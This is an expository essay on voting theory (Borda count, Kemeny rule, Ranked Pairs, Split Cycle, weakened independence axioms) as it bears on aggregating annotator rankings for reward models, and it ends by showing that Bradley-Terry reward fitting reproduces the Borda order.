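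The factor of two fits the example well if the observer has no reason to think that the gap between people's top two alternatives is larger or smaller than the gap between their bottom two. In the first profile, the observer should then expect the difference between x and y to matter twice as much to each of the 45 people as to each of the 55. If utilities are comparable between people, x has the greater expected total, by 90 to 55. In the second profile, the expected gaps are equal, so y wins by 55 to 45.

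Exchangeability sounds implausible for any particular set of alternatives, but Maskin defends it as an assumption about someone who chooses the rule before knowing the alternatives. Such a person has no grounds for treating "x" differently from "z".

### Modified independence and vote-splitting

Maskin replaces IIA with a weaker condition, *modified IIA* (MIIA). If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, and puts the same number of alternatives between them in one profile as in the other, then the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both.

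The Borda count satisfies MIIA because the number of alternatives a person ranks between x and y determines how much that person adds to the difference between x's and y's scores. Someone who puts x above y with k alternatives in between adds k + 1 points to x's lead. MIIA allows the reversal in the table because the 45 people have one alternative between x and y in the first profile and none in the second.

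Much of the appeal of IIA is that it prevents *vote-splitting*, in which two similar candidates divide their support and a less popular one wins. Maskin argues that MIIA is strong enough to do this. He uses an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States, many of which used *plurality rule*, where the candidate with the most first places wins:

| | 40% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
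| First profile | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| Second profile | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

In the first profile, Trump wins under plurality rule with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. In the second, Kasich wins with 60 per cent. The middle group moved Rubio from first place to last, but never ranks him between Kasich and Trump. MIIA therefore requires Kasich and Trump to be ranked the same way in both profiles, and plurality rule violates it. Under the Borda count, with 100 voters, Kasich beats Trump by 20 points in both profiles.

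A runoff between the top two candidates can fail in the same way. If the middle group has 35 per cent and the last group 25, Kasich comes third in the first profile and misses the runoff, where Trump beats Rubio. In the second profile Kasich wins outright.

How well MIIA protects against spoilers depends on what counts as one. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of alternatives, so Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as ranked last by everybody. His definition of a spoiler therefore covers only candidates who change the result by moving from last place to first in some rankings. In the earlier example, everyone ranks z last in the second profile, and y wins. When 45 people move z up to second place, x wins. Most people would say that z had spoiled the election for y. Maskin would reply that z took no first places from y, and that its new position only showed how much the 45 people disliked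 y. So MIIA stops a third alternative from splitting the vote, but adding one can still change the winner. This matters more when somebody can choose which alternatives to add, particularly near-copies of existing ones.

### Why MIIA leads to the Borda count

Relaxing IIA as far as MIIA leaves surprisingly little choice. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that produces a complete, transitive social preference and satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and these three conditions:

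- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y in some people's rankings, it cannot fall relative to y in the social ranking. If x and y were tied and some people switch from y to x, x moves ahead.
- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups each produce the same strict social ranking, the alternative at the top of it also comes top when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: as the shares of people with each ranking change gradually, society cannot jump from strictly preferring x to strictly preferring y without passing through a tie.

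Pareto and non-dictatorship follow from these conditions, so Maskin doesn't need to assume them. A 1974 theorem by Peyton Young also singled out the Borda count, but it used a much more demanding form of consistency. With anonymity and neutrality, Young's version already rules out everything except *scoring rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each place. Almost every rule in the literature satisfies ranking consistency, so Maskin's theorem relies mainly on MIIA to rule out the alternatives to the Borda count.

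The Condorcet cycle shows where the points come from. Suppose a third of people rank the responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same profile, so if society ranked A above B, it would also have to rank B above C and C above A. That is a circle, so A and B must tie. The people with ABC and those with CAB all put A one place above B, and MIIA makes their rankings interchangeable for this comparison. So A and B tie whenever two-thirds of people put A one place ahead and one-third put B two places ahead. By positive responsiveness, A wins if more than two-thirds put it one place ahead and the rest put B two places ahead, and loses if fewer than two-thirds do. The Borda count gives the same result because one two-place lead cancels two one-place leads.

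For other profiles, Maskin divides the population into groups in which symmetry forces a tie, then combines the groups using ranking consistency and continuity. None of his axioms specifies how to weigh one person's strength of preference against another's. As he points out, the two-to-one exchange rate follows only from the axioms together.

*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows that rules other than the Borda count become possible without ranking consistency. Gendler's construction divides the six strict rankings of three alternatives into two cycles, one containing ABC, BCA and CAB and the other containing ACB, CBA and BAC. To compare alternatives x and y, the Borda count adds x's lead over y in one cycle to its lead in the other. Gendler's rule adds the same two leads but gives more weight to the cycle that contains more people.

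He illustrates this with 31 people, of whom 19 put x one place above y, 4 put y one place above x, and 8 put y two places above x. The 19 and the 8 belong to one cycle, where x leads by 19 − (8 × 2) = 3 points. The other 4 belong to a second cycle, where y leads by 4 points. The Borda count therefore ranks y above x by one point. Gendler's rule multiplies the first lead by 62 + 27 = 89 and the second by 62 + 4 = 66, so x wins by 267 points to 264. The rule satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness.

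These exceptions disappear with a fourth alternative. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler proves that with four or more alternatives and finitely many people, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, its reverse, and a permanent tie between all the alternatives. Pareto rules out the last two. Ranking consistency and continuity are no longer needed as assumptions.

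Gendler's second result is the most useful for a developer, who has a finite number of annotators and usually more than three possible responses. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of people, and he left the finite case as an open question. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) answers that question by replacing continuity with a robustness condition, which requires that a small change in people's preferences not change the result too much.

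Maskin's theorem also depends on anonymity and neutrality. A developer who drops anonymity by counting expert annotators twice, or neutrality by giving cautious responses a fixed bonus, can use a modified Borda count that still satisfies MIIA. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (2024) weakens anonymity, requiring only that everyone has an equivalent position in the system, as with voters in equal-sized districts, and finds that non-Borda rules for three alternatives become possible again. Maskin leaves open whether his theorem holds in full for rules that pick a winner without ranking the rest.

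The choice of MIIA also matters, because *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens IIA in a different way, and its axioms single out a different method. Giving up IIA therefore doesn't commit anyone to the Borda count unless they also accept that the number of alternatives between x and y is the right extra information to use.

### Overriding a majority

In the first profile of Maskin's example, the Borda count chooses x, even though y is the favourite of 55 people out of 100 and beats both x and z by 55 to 45. An alternative that beats every other head to head is a *Condorcet winner*, and many theorists think a good rule should always choose it.

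With more alternatives, a much larger majority can lose. Suppose 100 people rank 100 responses, and 98 of the people put y first and x second. The other two put x first and y last. The 98 people give y a lead of 98 points over x, but the other two give x a lead of 2 × 99 = 198 points, so x wins. In general, when people divide in this way over m alternatives, y needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the people to win. The same threshold prevented circles in the acyclic rules, but here the minority gets its favourite chosen instead of only forcing a tie.

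The best defence of the Borda count is that a majority vote ignores how much each side stands to lose. In Maskin's example, everyone ranks x first or second, whereas 45 people rank y last. If the gaps in the rankings reflect real differences in strength of preference, choosing x hurts the majority less than choosing y would hurt the minority. A Condorcet winner also can never come last under the Borda count, because it gets more than half the votes against every other alternative and so its Borda score is always above average.

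*Baldwin's rule* is a compromise that responds to that limit. It removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores without it, and repeats until one remains. A Condorcet winner survives every round. In Maskin's example, the rule eliminates z first, and y then beats x by 55 to 45. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) gives axioms for this rule and for the related Nanson rule, which also eliminates alternatives by Borda score. But protecting Condorcet winners means giving up more of IIA than the Borda count does. Baldwin's rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity and neutrality, so by Gendler's theorem it must violate MIIA when there are four or more alternatives.

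Maskin has also helped argue for majority rule. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) shows that majority rule satisfies IIA and four other standard axioms on a bigger class of restrictions on people's rankings than essentially any other rule. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds that the Borda count satisfies IIA only for small sets of permitted rankings, with few possible winners. If a developer has good reason to think that majority rule won't produce cycles, the Borda count gives up IIA for no gain in transitivity, and only the argument from strength of preference remains in its favour.

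### How much does a position reveal?

That argument is weaker than the scores make it look. Maskin's inequality is about averages, and individuals can differ widely. One person might rank x, z, y and regard all three as nearly equal, while another ranks y immediately above x and cares intensely about the difference. The Borda count gives the first person's preference between x and y twice the weight of the second's.

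With more than three alternatives, exchangeability doesn't make the Borda count's weights right, even on average. Suppose people's utilities for four alternatives are always 10, 9, 1 and 0, in any order. Alternatives one place apart differ by 3.3 on average, those two places apart by 9, and those three places apart by 10. The Borda count weights these gaps as 1, 2 and 3, which is proportional to 3.3, 6.7 and 10, so it undervalues the two-place gap. Its evenly spaced points follow from Maskin's other axioms, not from his assumption about utilities.

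A developer who has read the responses also knows more than Maskin's observer. If z is a copy of x with one spelling mistake, most people who prefer x to y will rank them x, z, y, however little they care about y. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption before anyone has seen the alternatives, but it becomes less reasonable as one learns more about them.

Maskin can fairly answer that IIA discards this evidence completely, and that weak evidence is better than none. Asking people for their utilities directly would produce answers that are hard to check. An experimenter can test a claim to prefer x to y by offering both and seeing which the person takes, but no comparable test exists for a claim to prefer x ten times as strongly. Offering people lotteries would measure their attitude to risk rather than the strength of their preferences. People also have a motive to exaggerate their utilities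 even when there are only two alternatives, a case in which a ranking would give them nothing to exaggerate.

This reply is effective against collecting raw utilities, but less so against rules that use only the direction of each preference in a ranking. Those rules don't rely on any assumption about preference strength that could be wrong.

### Insincere rankings

The same example shows how people can exploit the Borda count by lying about an alternative they don't want. Suppose the second profile is sincere, so everyone thinks z is the worst alternative and y wins. If the 45 people who prefer x pretend to rank z above y, they produce the first profile and x wins.

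The other 55 people can do the same by pretending to prefer z to x. The scores are then 110 for y, 100 for z and 90 for x. Now y is first again, but z comes second even though everybody sincerely ranks it last. A developer who used that ranking to train a model would teach it that z is better than x.

No reasonable rule avoids the problem entirely. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three alternatives can win, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings either has a dictator or sometimes rewards people for ranking insincerely. But under the Borda count it is easy to see how to manipulate the result, and easy to do it, since moving a rival to the bottom always helps one's favourite against it. With 100 responses, the two people who defeated the other 98 might have ranked y last because they hated it or because they knew how the scoring worked,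 and their rankings would look the same either way.

How serious a problem strategic ranking is depends on who supplies the rankings. Paid annotators who compare answers to strangers' questions usually have little to gain from lying, but Stanford's chapter warns that annotators may behave strategically if they think certain patterns of answers will benefit them. An organised group of users rating a model's political answers would have an obvious motive to misreport their preferences.

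## Do Kemeny's rule and other majority-based rules give up less?

The Borda count can pass over a response that beats every other response head to head. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that never does this and still returns a complete, transitive ranking. It chooses the ranking that is closest, in total, to everybody's individual rankings. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, measure closeness by counting pairs. The swap distance d(r, s) between two rankings r and s is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. When people submit the rankings R₁, …, Rₙ, the *Kemeny rule* selects the ranking r that minimises

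d(r, R₁) + d(r, R₂) + … + d(r, Rₙ).

If nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives, each person either agrees or disagrees with r about each pair, so the rule also maximises the number of agreements. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except IIA.

### Twenty-three people and three different winners

Conitzer and colleagues give a profile on which well-known rules disagree:

| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
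|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The Borda scores are 25 for C, 24 for B and 20 for A, which gives the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes, removes C and then B, so it ranks them A, B, C.

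For the Kemeny rule, we count how many people agree with each possible ranking about each pair:

| Ranking | Agree on A and B | Agree on B and C | Agree on A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 11 | 13 | 15 | 39 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 10 | 15 | 36 |
| A, B, C | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| B, A, C | 11 | 13 | 8 | 32 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 |

The Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, with 39 agreements out of a possible 69. It overrules only the majority for A over B, which is the narrowest of the three. Condorcet also recommended overruling the narrowest majority, in 1785. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), his proposal is clear for three alternatives, where many modern rules, including Kemeny's, agree with it, but vague for four or more.

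### What survives of independence

A Condorcet winner always comes first in the Kemeny ranking. If it were any lower, swapping it with the alternative directly above it would change the order of only that pair, and more people would agree with the new order than with the old one. By the same argument, no majority opposes the order of two adjacent alternatives in a Kemeny ranking.

Setting ties aside, the Kemeny rule returns the majority ranking whenever the majorities don't form a cycle. It can therefore violate IIA between two profiles only if at least one of them contains a cycle. The Borda count can violate IIA even when neither profile has a cycle, as in Maskin's example, where it reversed x and y.

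Peyton Young showed that the Kemeny rule also satisfies a weaker form of independence called *local independence*. Boehmer and colleagues explain this as meaning that removing the first or last alternative from the social ranking does not change the order of the rest. Repeating this at either end shows that every consecutive block of the ranking keeps its order when all the alternatives outside it are removed. This holds because reordering a block changes only the disagreements within it, so if another order of the block had fewer disagreements, using it would improve the full ranking.

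In the 23-person profile, the Kemeny rule ranks the responses B, C, A. B still beats C if A is unavailable, and C still beats A if B is unavailable. The Borda count ranks them C, B, A, but reverses B and C once A is gone, because B beats C by 13 to 10. The Kemeny order can also change, but only if the middle response is removed. Without C, A beats B by 12 to 11. So under the Kemeny rule, a filter that blocks the three lowest-ranked responses leaves the others in order, but one that blocks a response in the middle may reverse the responses on either side of it.

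The Kemeny rule gives up more than the Borda count in one respect, because it violates MIIA as well as IIA. Suppose the four people with the ranking CAB move C to the bottom, so that they now have ABC. Nobody has changed their ranking of A and B or the number of alternatives between them. But A now beats C by 12 to 11, which breaks the cycle, and the Kemeny ranking, which had B above A, becomes ABC. Under the Borda count, B leads A by four points in both profiles.

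### Combining groups

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral rule that satisfies Pareto, Condorcet's principle and consistency, with the last two adapted to rules that return rankings. Consistency, now usually called *reinforcement*, requires that if two separate groups select the same ranking, they also select it when they vote together. Kemeny's rule satisfies it because agreements add up across groups, so a ranking with the most agreements in each group also has the most in the combined group.

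Young later found a second characterisation, which uses local independence instead of Condorcet's principle. As Boehmer and colleagues state it, the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, local independence and unanimity (if everyone submits the same ranking, the rule returns it). The Borda count satisfies all of these except local independence. Maskin's theorem also uses anonymity, neutrality and a form of consistency, but combined with MIIA these lead to the Borda count. A developer who accepts the shared conditions can therefore choose between the two rules by deciding which part of IIA to keep.

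Reinforcement protects whole rankings, but it doesn't protect winners. Suppose a developer collects rankings in two countries:

| | Rankings | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First country | 4 ABC, 6 BCA, 5 CAB | B, C, A |
| Second country | 5 BAC, 4 ABC | B, A, C |

B wins in both. But in the combined group of 24, A beats both B and C by 13 to 11, so A wins. The two countries disagreed about the rest of the ranking, so reinforcement doesn't apply. As *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* recounts, Young and Levenglick showed that no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can satisfy reinforcement for winners. The Borda count does satisfy it, because the scores from the two groups add up.

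The Kemeny rule is less vulnerable to insincere rankings, at least with three alternatives. In the previous section, lying about z changed the Borda winner from y to x, but it could not change the Kemeny winner, because 55 people out of 100 would still prefer y to each of the others. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) notes that with three alternatives the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can bring the social ranking closer to their own by lying. The paper also proves that, under mild extra assumptions, any strategyproof rule that copies the majority ranking when there is one must choose a Kemeny ranking. Someone who cares only about which response comes first can still sometimes gain by lying, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

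### A best guess at the true ranking

Condorcet thought of voting as a way of finding the right answer. In his view there is a correct ranking, and people disagree because they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each person orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is more than a half, and that the errors are independent. If a possible true ranking has a agreements with the 23 people, the likelihood of their votes is proportional to

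pᵃ(1 − p)⁶⁹⁻ᵃ.

This likelihood is highest for the ranking with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. If p is 0.6, each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The votes are therefore 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely if the true ranking is B, C, A as if it is C, A, B.

The alternative at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative. The 23-person profile is an example. If all six rankings were equally probable before the vote, adding up the probabilities of the two rankings that each response heads gives:

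| Accuracy on each pair | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 60% | 6% | 55% | 39% |

If people are right less than about 54.4 per cent of the time, the option most likely to be best is C, the Borda winner, but above that rate it is B. A developer who wants one good response, and whose annotators do little better than chance, therefore has a reason to prefer the Borda count even on Condorcet's own assumptions.

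It is unrealistic to assume that annotators are equally accurate on every pair of chatbot responses, because they can tell a useful answer from gibberish more reliably than they can tell two useful answers apart. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* shows that when accuracy varies between pairs, the most likely ranking may differ from the Kemeny ranking, place another alternative above a Condorcet winner, and violate local independence.

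There may also be no true ranking to find. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young contrasts Condorcet's aim of finding the true ranking with the aim of finding a fair compromise between people who want different things, and shows that under suitable conditions the same method serves both. This helps a developer who can't tell whether annotators disagree about facts or about values. The Kemeny ranking is a reasonable compromise either way, because it minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the annotators' rankings.

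### Long lists and near-copies

Three responses have six possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so checking every ranking soon becomes impractical. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that finding a Kemeny ranking is equivalent to a problem about networks. Each majority comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser, labelled with the margin, and the task is to remove arrows with the smallest possible total margin so that no cycle remains. This problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that solves all large cases quickly. It is easy when there are no cycles, because a developer can follow the majorities.

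Even checking that a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard in general. Boehmer and colleagues see this as a problem for accountability, since outsiders could not easily audit the result. They also tested simpler rules on simulated profiles of 100 people and ten alternatives. When they generated preferences from the distances between people and alternatives in a space, rankings based on Borda scores came close to the Kemeny ranking. In a further simulation, methods that eliminate the worst alternative round by round, such as Baldwin's rule, most closely matched the top places in the Kemeny ranking.

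The Kemeny rule is also hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list all the model's possible responses. A reward model can score a new response by itself, but the Kemeny rule can only rank a response together with the others. A developer could sample ten responses and rank only those. However, local independence guarantees that their order matches the full ranking only if the ten are consecutive in that ranking, and a random sample almost certainly won't be.

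Samples from one model also tend to contain near-copies. A *clone* is an alternative so similar to another that everyone ranks the two next to each other. In the 23-person profile, replace A with several clones, and ignore comparisons between the clones, which do not affect the contest:

| Copies of A | Agreements with B, C, then all copies of A | Agreements with C, all copies of A, then B |
|---|---|---|
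| 1 | 39 | 37 |
| 2 | 65 | 64 |
| 3 | 91 | 91 |
| 4 | 117 | 118 |

With four copies, C wins and B drops from first place to last, although nobody has changed their mind. Each extra copy adds 26 agreements to the first ranking and 27 to the second. The Kemeny rule adds up agreements over all pairs, so enough copies can make this small difference outweigh the majority for B over C.

### Forbidding only reversals

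The Borda count and the Kemeny rule can both reverse a strict social preference between two responses even when nobody has changed how they compare the two. *Weak IIA*, which Holliday and Kelley credit to Baigent (1987), forbids only such reversals. If society strictly prefers x to y at one profile, then at any other profile where everyone compares x and y the same way, society may be indifferent between them but may not strictly prefer y to x.

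Weakening IIA this far is not enough by itself. Baigent proved that if there are at least four alternatives, any rule that satisfies weak IIA and Pareto and always returns a complete, transitive social preference has a *weak dictator*, someone whose strict preference for any x over any y guarantees that society ranks x at least as high as y. A weak dictator has a veto, which is less power than Arrow's dictator has, since society always adopts the strict preferences of Arrow's dictator. (Baigent's original theorem also covered three alternatives, but Campbell and Kelly showed in 2000 that it needs at least four.)

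The result is even worse if the rule treats everyone equally, because then everyone must be a weak dictator. Any disagreement about a pair would produce a tie, and the example of Dana and Emil in the proof of Gibbard's theorem showed that full transitivity rules this out. With four or more alternatives, every anonymous rule that satisfies Pareto and returns a full ranking must therefore sometimes reverse a strict preference, however it scores the responses.

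Relaxing transitivity alone leads to the vetoer theorems when there are many alternatives. Holliday and Kelley therefore relax both conditions.

### Letting the standard depend on context

Holliday and Kelley compare two profiles. In the first, Dana and Farah rank the responses ABC and Emil ranks them BAC. In the second, Dana ranks them ABC, Emil BCA and Farah CAB. Dana and Farah prefer A to B in both profiles, and Emil prefers B to A in both. In the first profile, it seems reasonable for society to prefer A to B. The second is the Condorcet cycle, where majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A rule that treats people and responses equally and avoids cycles cannot prefer any response to another in the second profile. IIA requires society to rank A and B the same way in both profiles, so such a rule cannot prefer A to B in the first profile either.

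Their *advantage-standard model* separates two questions that IIA runs together. One is how strong the case for x over y is, which depends only on how people compare x and y. The other is how strong the case has to be, which can depend on the rest of the profile. A rule fits the model if society strictly prefers x to y exactly when

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

The advantage of y over x must be the negative of the advantage of x over y, and the standard cannot be below zero. A natural measure of advantage is the majority margin, the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

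If the standard is always zero, the result is majority voting, with its cycles. A fixed standard high enough to rule out cycles gives the supermajority rule from the second section. With three alternatives, that rule requires more than two-thirds support, or at least 16 of the 23 people in the profile. No majority there is larger than 15, so all three responses tie. A standard that varies can be high where there is a cycle to break and low elsewhere.

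Every rule that fits the model satisfies weak IIA. For x to beat y at one profile, x's advantage over y must exceed a standard of zero or more, so it must be positive. At any other profile where people compare x and y the same way, y's advantage over x is negative, so y cannot beat x, although x may no longer beat y.

Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies weak IIA and a further condition, *orderability*. Orderability requires that the possible combinations of people's preferences between x and y can be ordered by how strongly each combination favours x, and that this order is the same in every context. Dodgson's rule ranks alternatives by how few swaps between neighbours in people's rankings would make each one a Condorcet winner, and it fails orderability. In a 43-person example, four people change how they rank x and z. In one context these changes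 turn a social preference for x into one for z, and in another they do the opposite.

### Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle

Nicolaus Tideman proposed *Ranked Pairs* in 1987. It takes the majorities from largest to smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked in. In the 23-person profile, C beats A by a margin of 7, B beats C by 3, and A beats B by 1. The rule locks in C over A, then B over C, and ignores A over B.

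Tideman then adds the preferences that follow by transitivity. B is above C and C is above A, so B is above A, which gives the Kemeny ranking B, C, A. This version is fully transitive if there are no ties, but it violates weak IIA. When the four people with CAB move C to the bottom, A becomes the Condorcet winner, and the rule reverses A and B, as the Kemeny rule did.

Holliday and Kelley keep only the preferences that the rule locks in. Society then has no strict preference between A and B in the original profile and prefers A to B in the changed one, so no reversal takes place. However, strict preference is now acyclic but not transitive. In the original profile, society prefers B to C and C to A, but does not prefer B to A. Both versions of the rule leave B as the only unbeaten response, so a developer who wants just a winner loses nothing by leaving out the implied preferences.

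*Split Cycle*, which Holliday and Pacuit developed, looks at each majority cycle separately, finds the smallest majority in it, and discards all the majorities it has found. Here it discards A over B and keeps the other two. For x to beat y, x's margin must exceed the weakest link in every chain of majorities that leads from y back to x. If there is more than one chain, the standard is the strongest of those weakest links. With three alternatives there can be only one:

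| Comparison | Advantage | Chain back | Standard | Strict preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | B beats C by 3, C beats A by 7 | 3 | No |
| B over C | 3 | C beats A by 7, A beats B by 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C over A | 7 | A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 | 1 | Yes |

After the four people move C to the bottom, C no longer beats A, so no chain leads from B back to A. The standard for A over B falls from 3 to 0, and A's margin of 1 is now enough. The other responses affect the result only by determining how large A's lead has to be.

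Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle also handle the copies of A better than the Kemeny rule does. Neither adds up majorities, so B remains the only unbeaten response however many copies there are.

Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs can differ when there are four responses. In an example from Holliday and Kelley, A beats D by 1 and B beats A by 3, while four larger majorities prefer A to C, C to B, D to B and D to C. Split Cycle discards B over A, the weakest majority in the cycle A, C, B, and A over D, the weakest in the cycle A, D, B. That leaves both A and D unbeaten. Ranked Pairs first locks in A over C and C over B, so it then rejects B over A. That leaves no chain from D back to A, so it locks in A over D, and A wins alone.

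Ranked Pairs is therefore more decisive in this case, but Split Cycle responds better to new participants. If x is unbeaten under Split Cycle, it stays unbeaten when someone who ranks it first joins. The newcomer reduces every rival's margin over x by one and lowers the standard that a rival has to exceed by at most one, so no rival can now beat x. Under Ranked Pairs, adding an annotator who ranks x first can make x lose, because a single ranking can change the order in which the rule locks in majorities, and this can change the standard by more than one.

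A third rule that fits the model, *Gillies covering*, keeps more transitivity but leaves more pairs unranked. It ranks x above y if x covers y, meaning that a majority prefers x to y and every alternative that beats x also beats y. If x covers y and y covers z, then anything that beats y also beats z. So x beats z, and anything that beats x beats y and therefore z, which means x covers z. Holliday and Kelley's version is transitive, treats people and alternatives equally, and has no vetoers. In the 23-person profile it ranks no pairs, because whenever one response beats another, some third response beats the first but not the second.

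| Rule | Result for the 23 people | Consistency of social preference | Weak IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | C, B, A | Complete and transitive | No |
| Kemeny | B, C, A | Complete and transitive | No |
| Ranked Pairs with implied preferences | B, C, A | Complete and transitive, without ties | No |
| Ranked Pairs, locked-in preferences only | B over C, C over A | Acyclic | Yes |
| Split Cycle | B over C, C over A | Acyclic | Yes |
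| Gillies covering | No strict preferences | Transitive but incomplete | Yes |

Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that society can choose an unbeaten alternative, and any finite list of alternatives has at least one if strict preference is acyclic. Unlike the Pareto extension rule, these rules don't let a single objector prevent every decision, though they can still leave several alternatives unbeaten.

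A reward model would undo this compromise. Suppose a developer fits scores to the output of Split Cycle in the 23-person profile. B must score higher than C, and C higher than A, so B must also score higher than A, even though Split Cycle gives no preference between them. If the four people then move C to the bottom, A must score higher than B, which is the reversal that weak IIA forbids. To keep weak IIA, the developer would have to use the pairwise preferences directly, for example by generating several responses and picking one that no other beats.

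## Which axioms do current training methods already break?

Developers who fit a reward model in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry model, are already using a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each response any score. Under these conditions, it violates IIA just as the Borda count does.

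Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Most early versions assumed that the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what the fit produces when the comparisons don't follow that model because their outcomes also depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as which annotator answered.

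### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let r(y) be the score of y. Write σ(d) for 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, which is the same as minimising

L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, this gives

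Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums now cover every response z other than y. The right side adds up y's support against each rival, which is its Borda score divided by the number of people. The left side is the total support that the model predicts for y. So the fit has to get each response's total right, but it can get the individual contests wrong.

The order follows once we add ½ to both sides, as if y also tied with itself. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, including y. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

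Maskin's first profile shows the effect. There, 45 people rank the responses x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. The fitted scores are about 1.52 for x, 0.99 for y and 0 for z:

| Contest | Actual support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 45% | 63% |
| x over z | 100% | 82% |
| y over z | 55% | 73% |

x totals 145 points in both columns. The model predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer x to y, but 55 per cent actually prefer y to x.

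In Maskin's second profile, the 45 people move z to the bottom and nobody changes how they compare x and y. The fit now puts y above x by about 0.2. (Since nobody prefers z to anything, its score would fall without limit. A small penalty on large scores prevents this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order survives the penalty.)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a similar reversal by training policies on synthetic preferences. The RLHF policy almost always chose blue, the majority's favourite, when only red and blue were available, but almost always chose red when green was added. Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings, not added alternatives. However, the Borda count orders red and blue the same way whether green is absent or everyone ranks it last, so the experiment also illustrates a violation of the condition.

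### Losing the majority and the utilities together

A reward model that ranks responses by Borda count can fail both the majority and the people with strong preferences, although the best argument for the Borda count was that it protects the second group from a lukewarm majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest at 0. Ninety per cent value b at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values c at 2. Sixty per cent prefer a to both b and c, and a also has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c. But the Borda count adds up the shares of annotators who prefer a response to each alternative, which gives b 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and a 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the reward model ranks b first.

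They also prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks responses by average value if people's values for each response vary around its average in the same way, and independently between responses. This assumption about variation could hold when annotators only make random errors. It fails in the example because people disagree far more about a than about b.

The same paper reports an experiment on combining conflicting standards in one model. The researchers used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness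 labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

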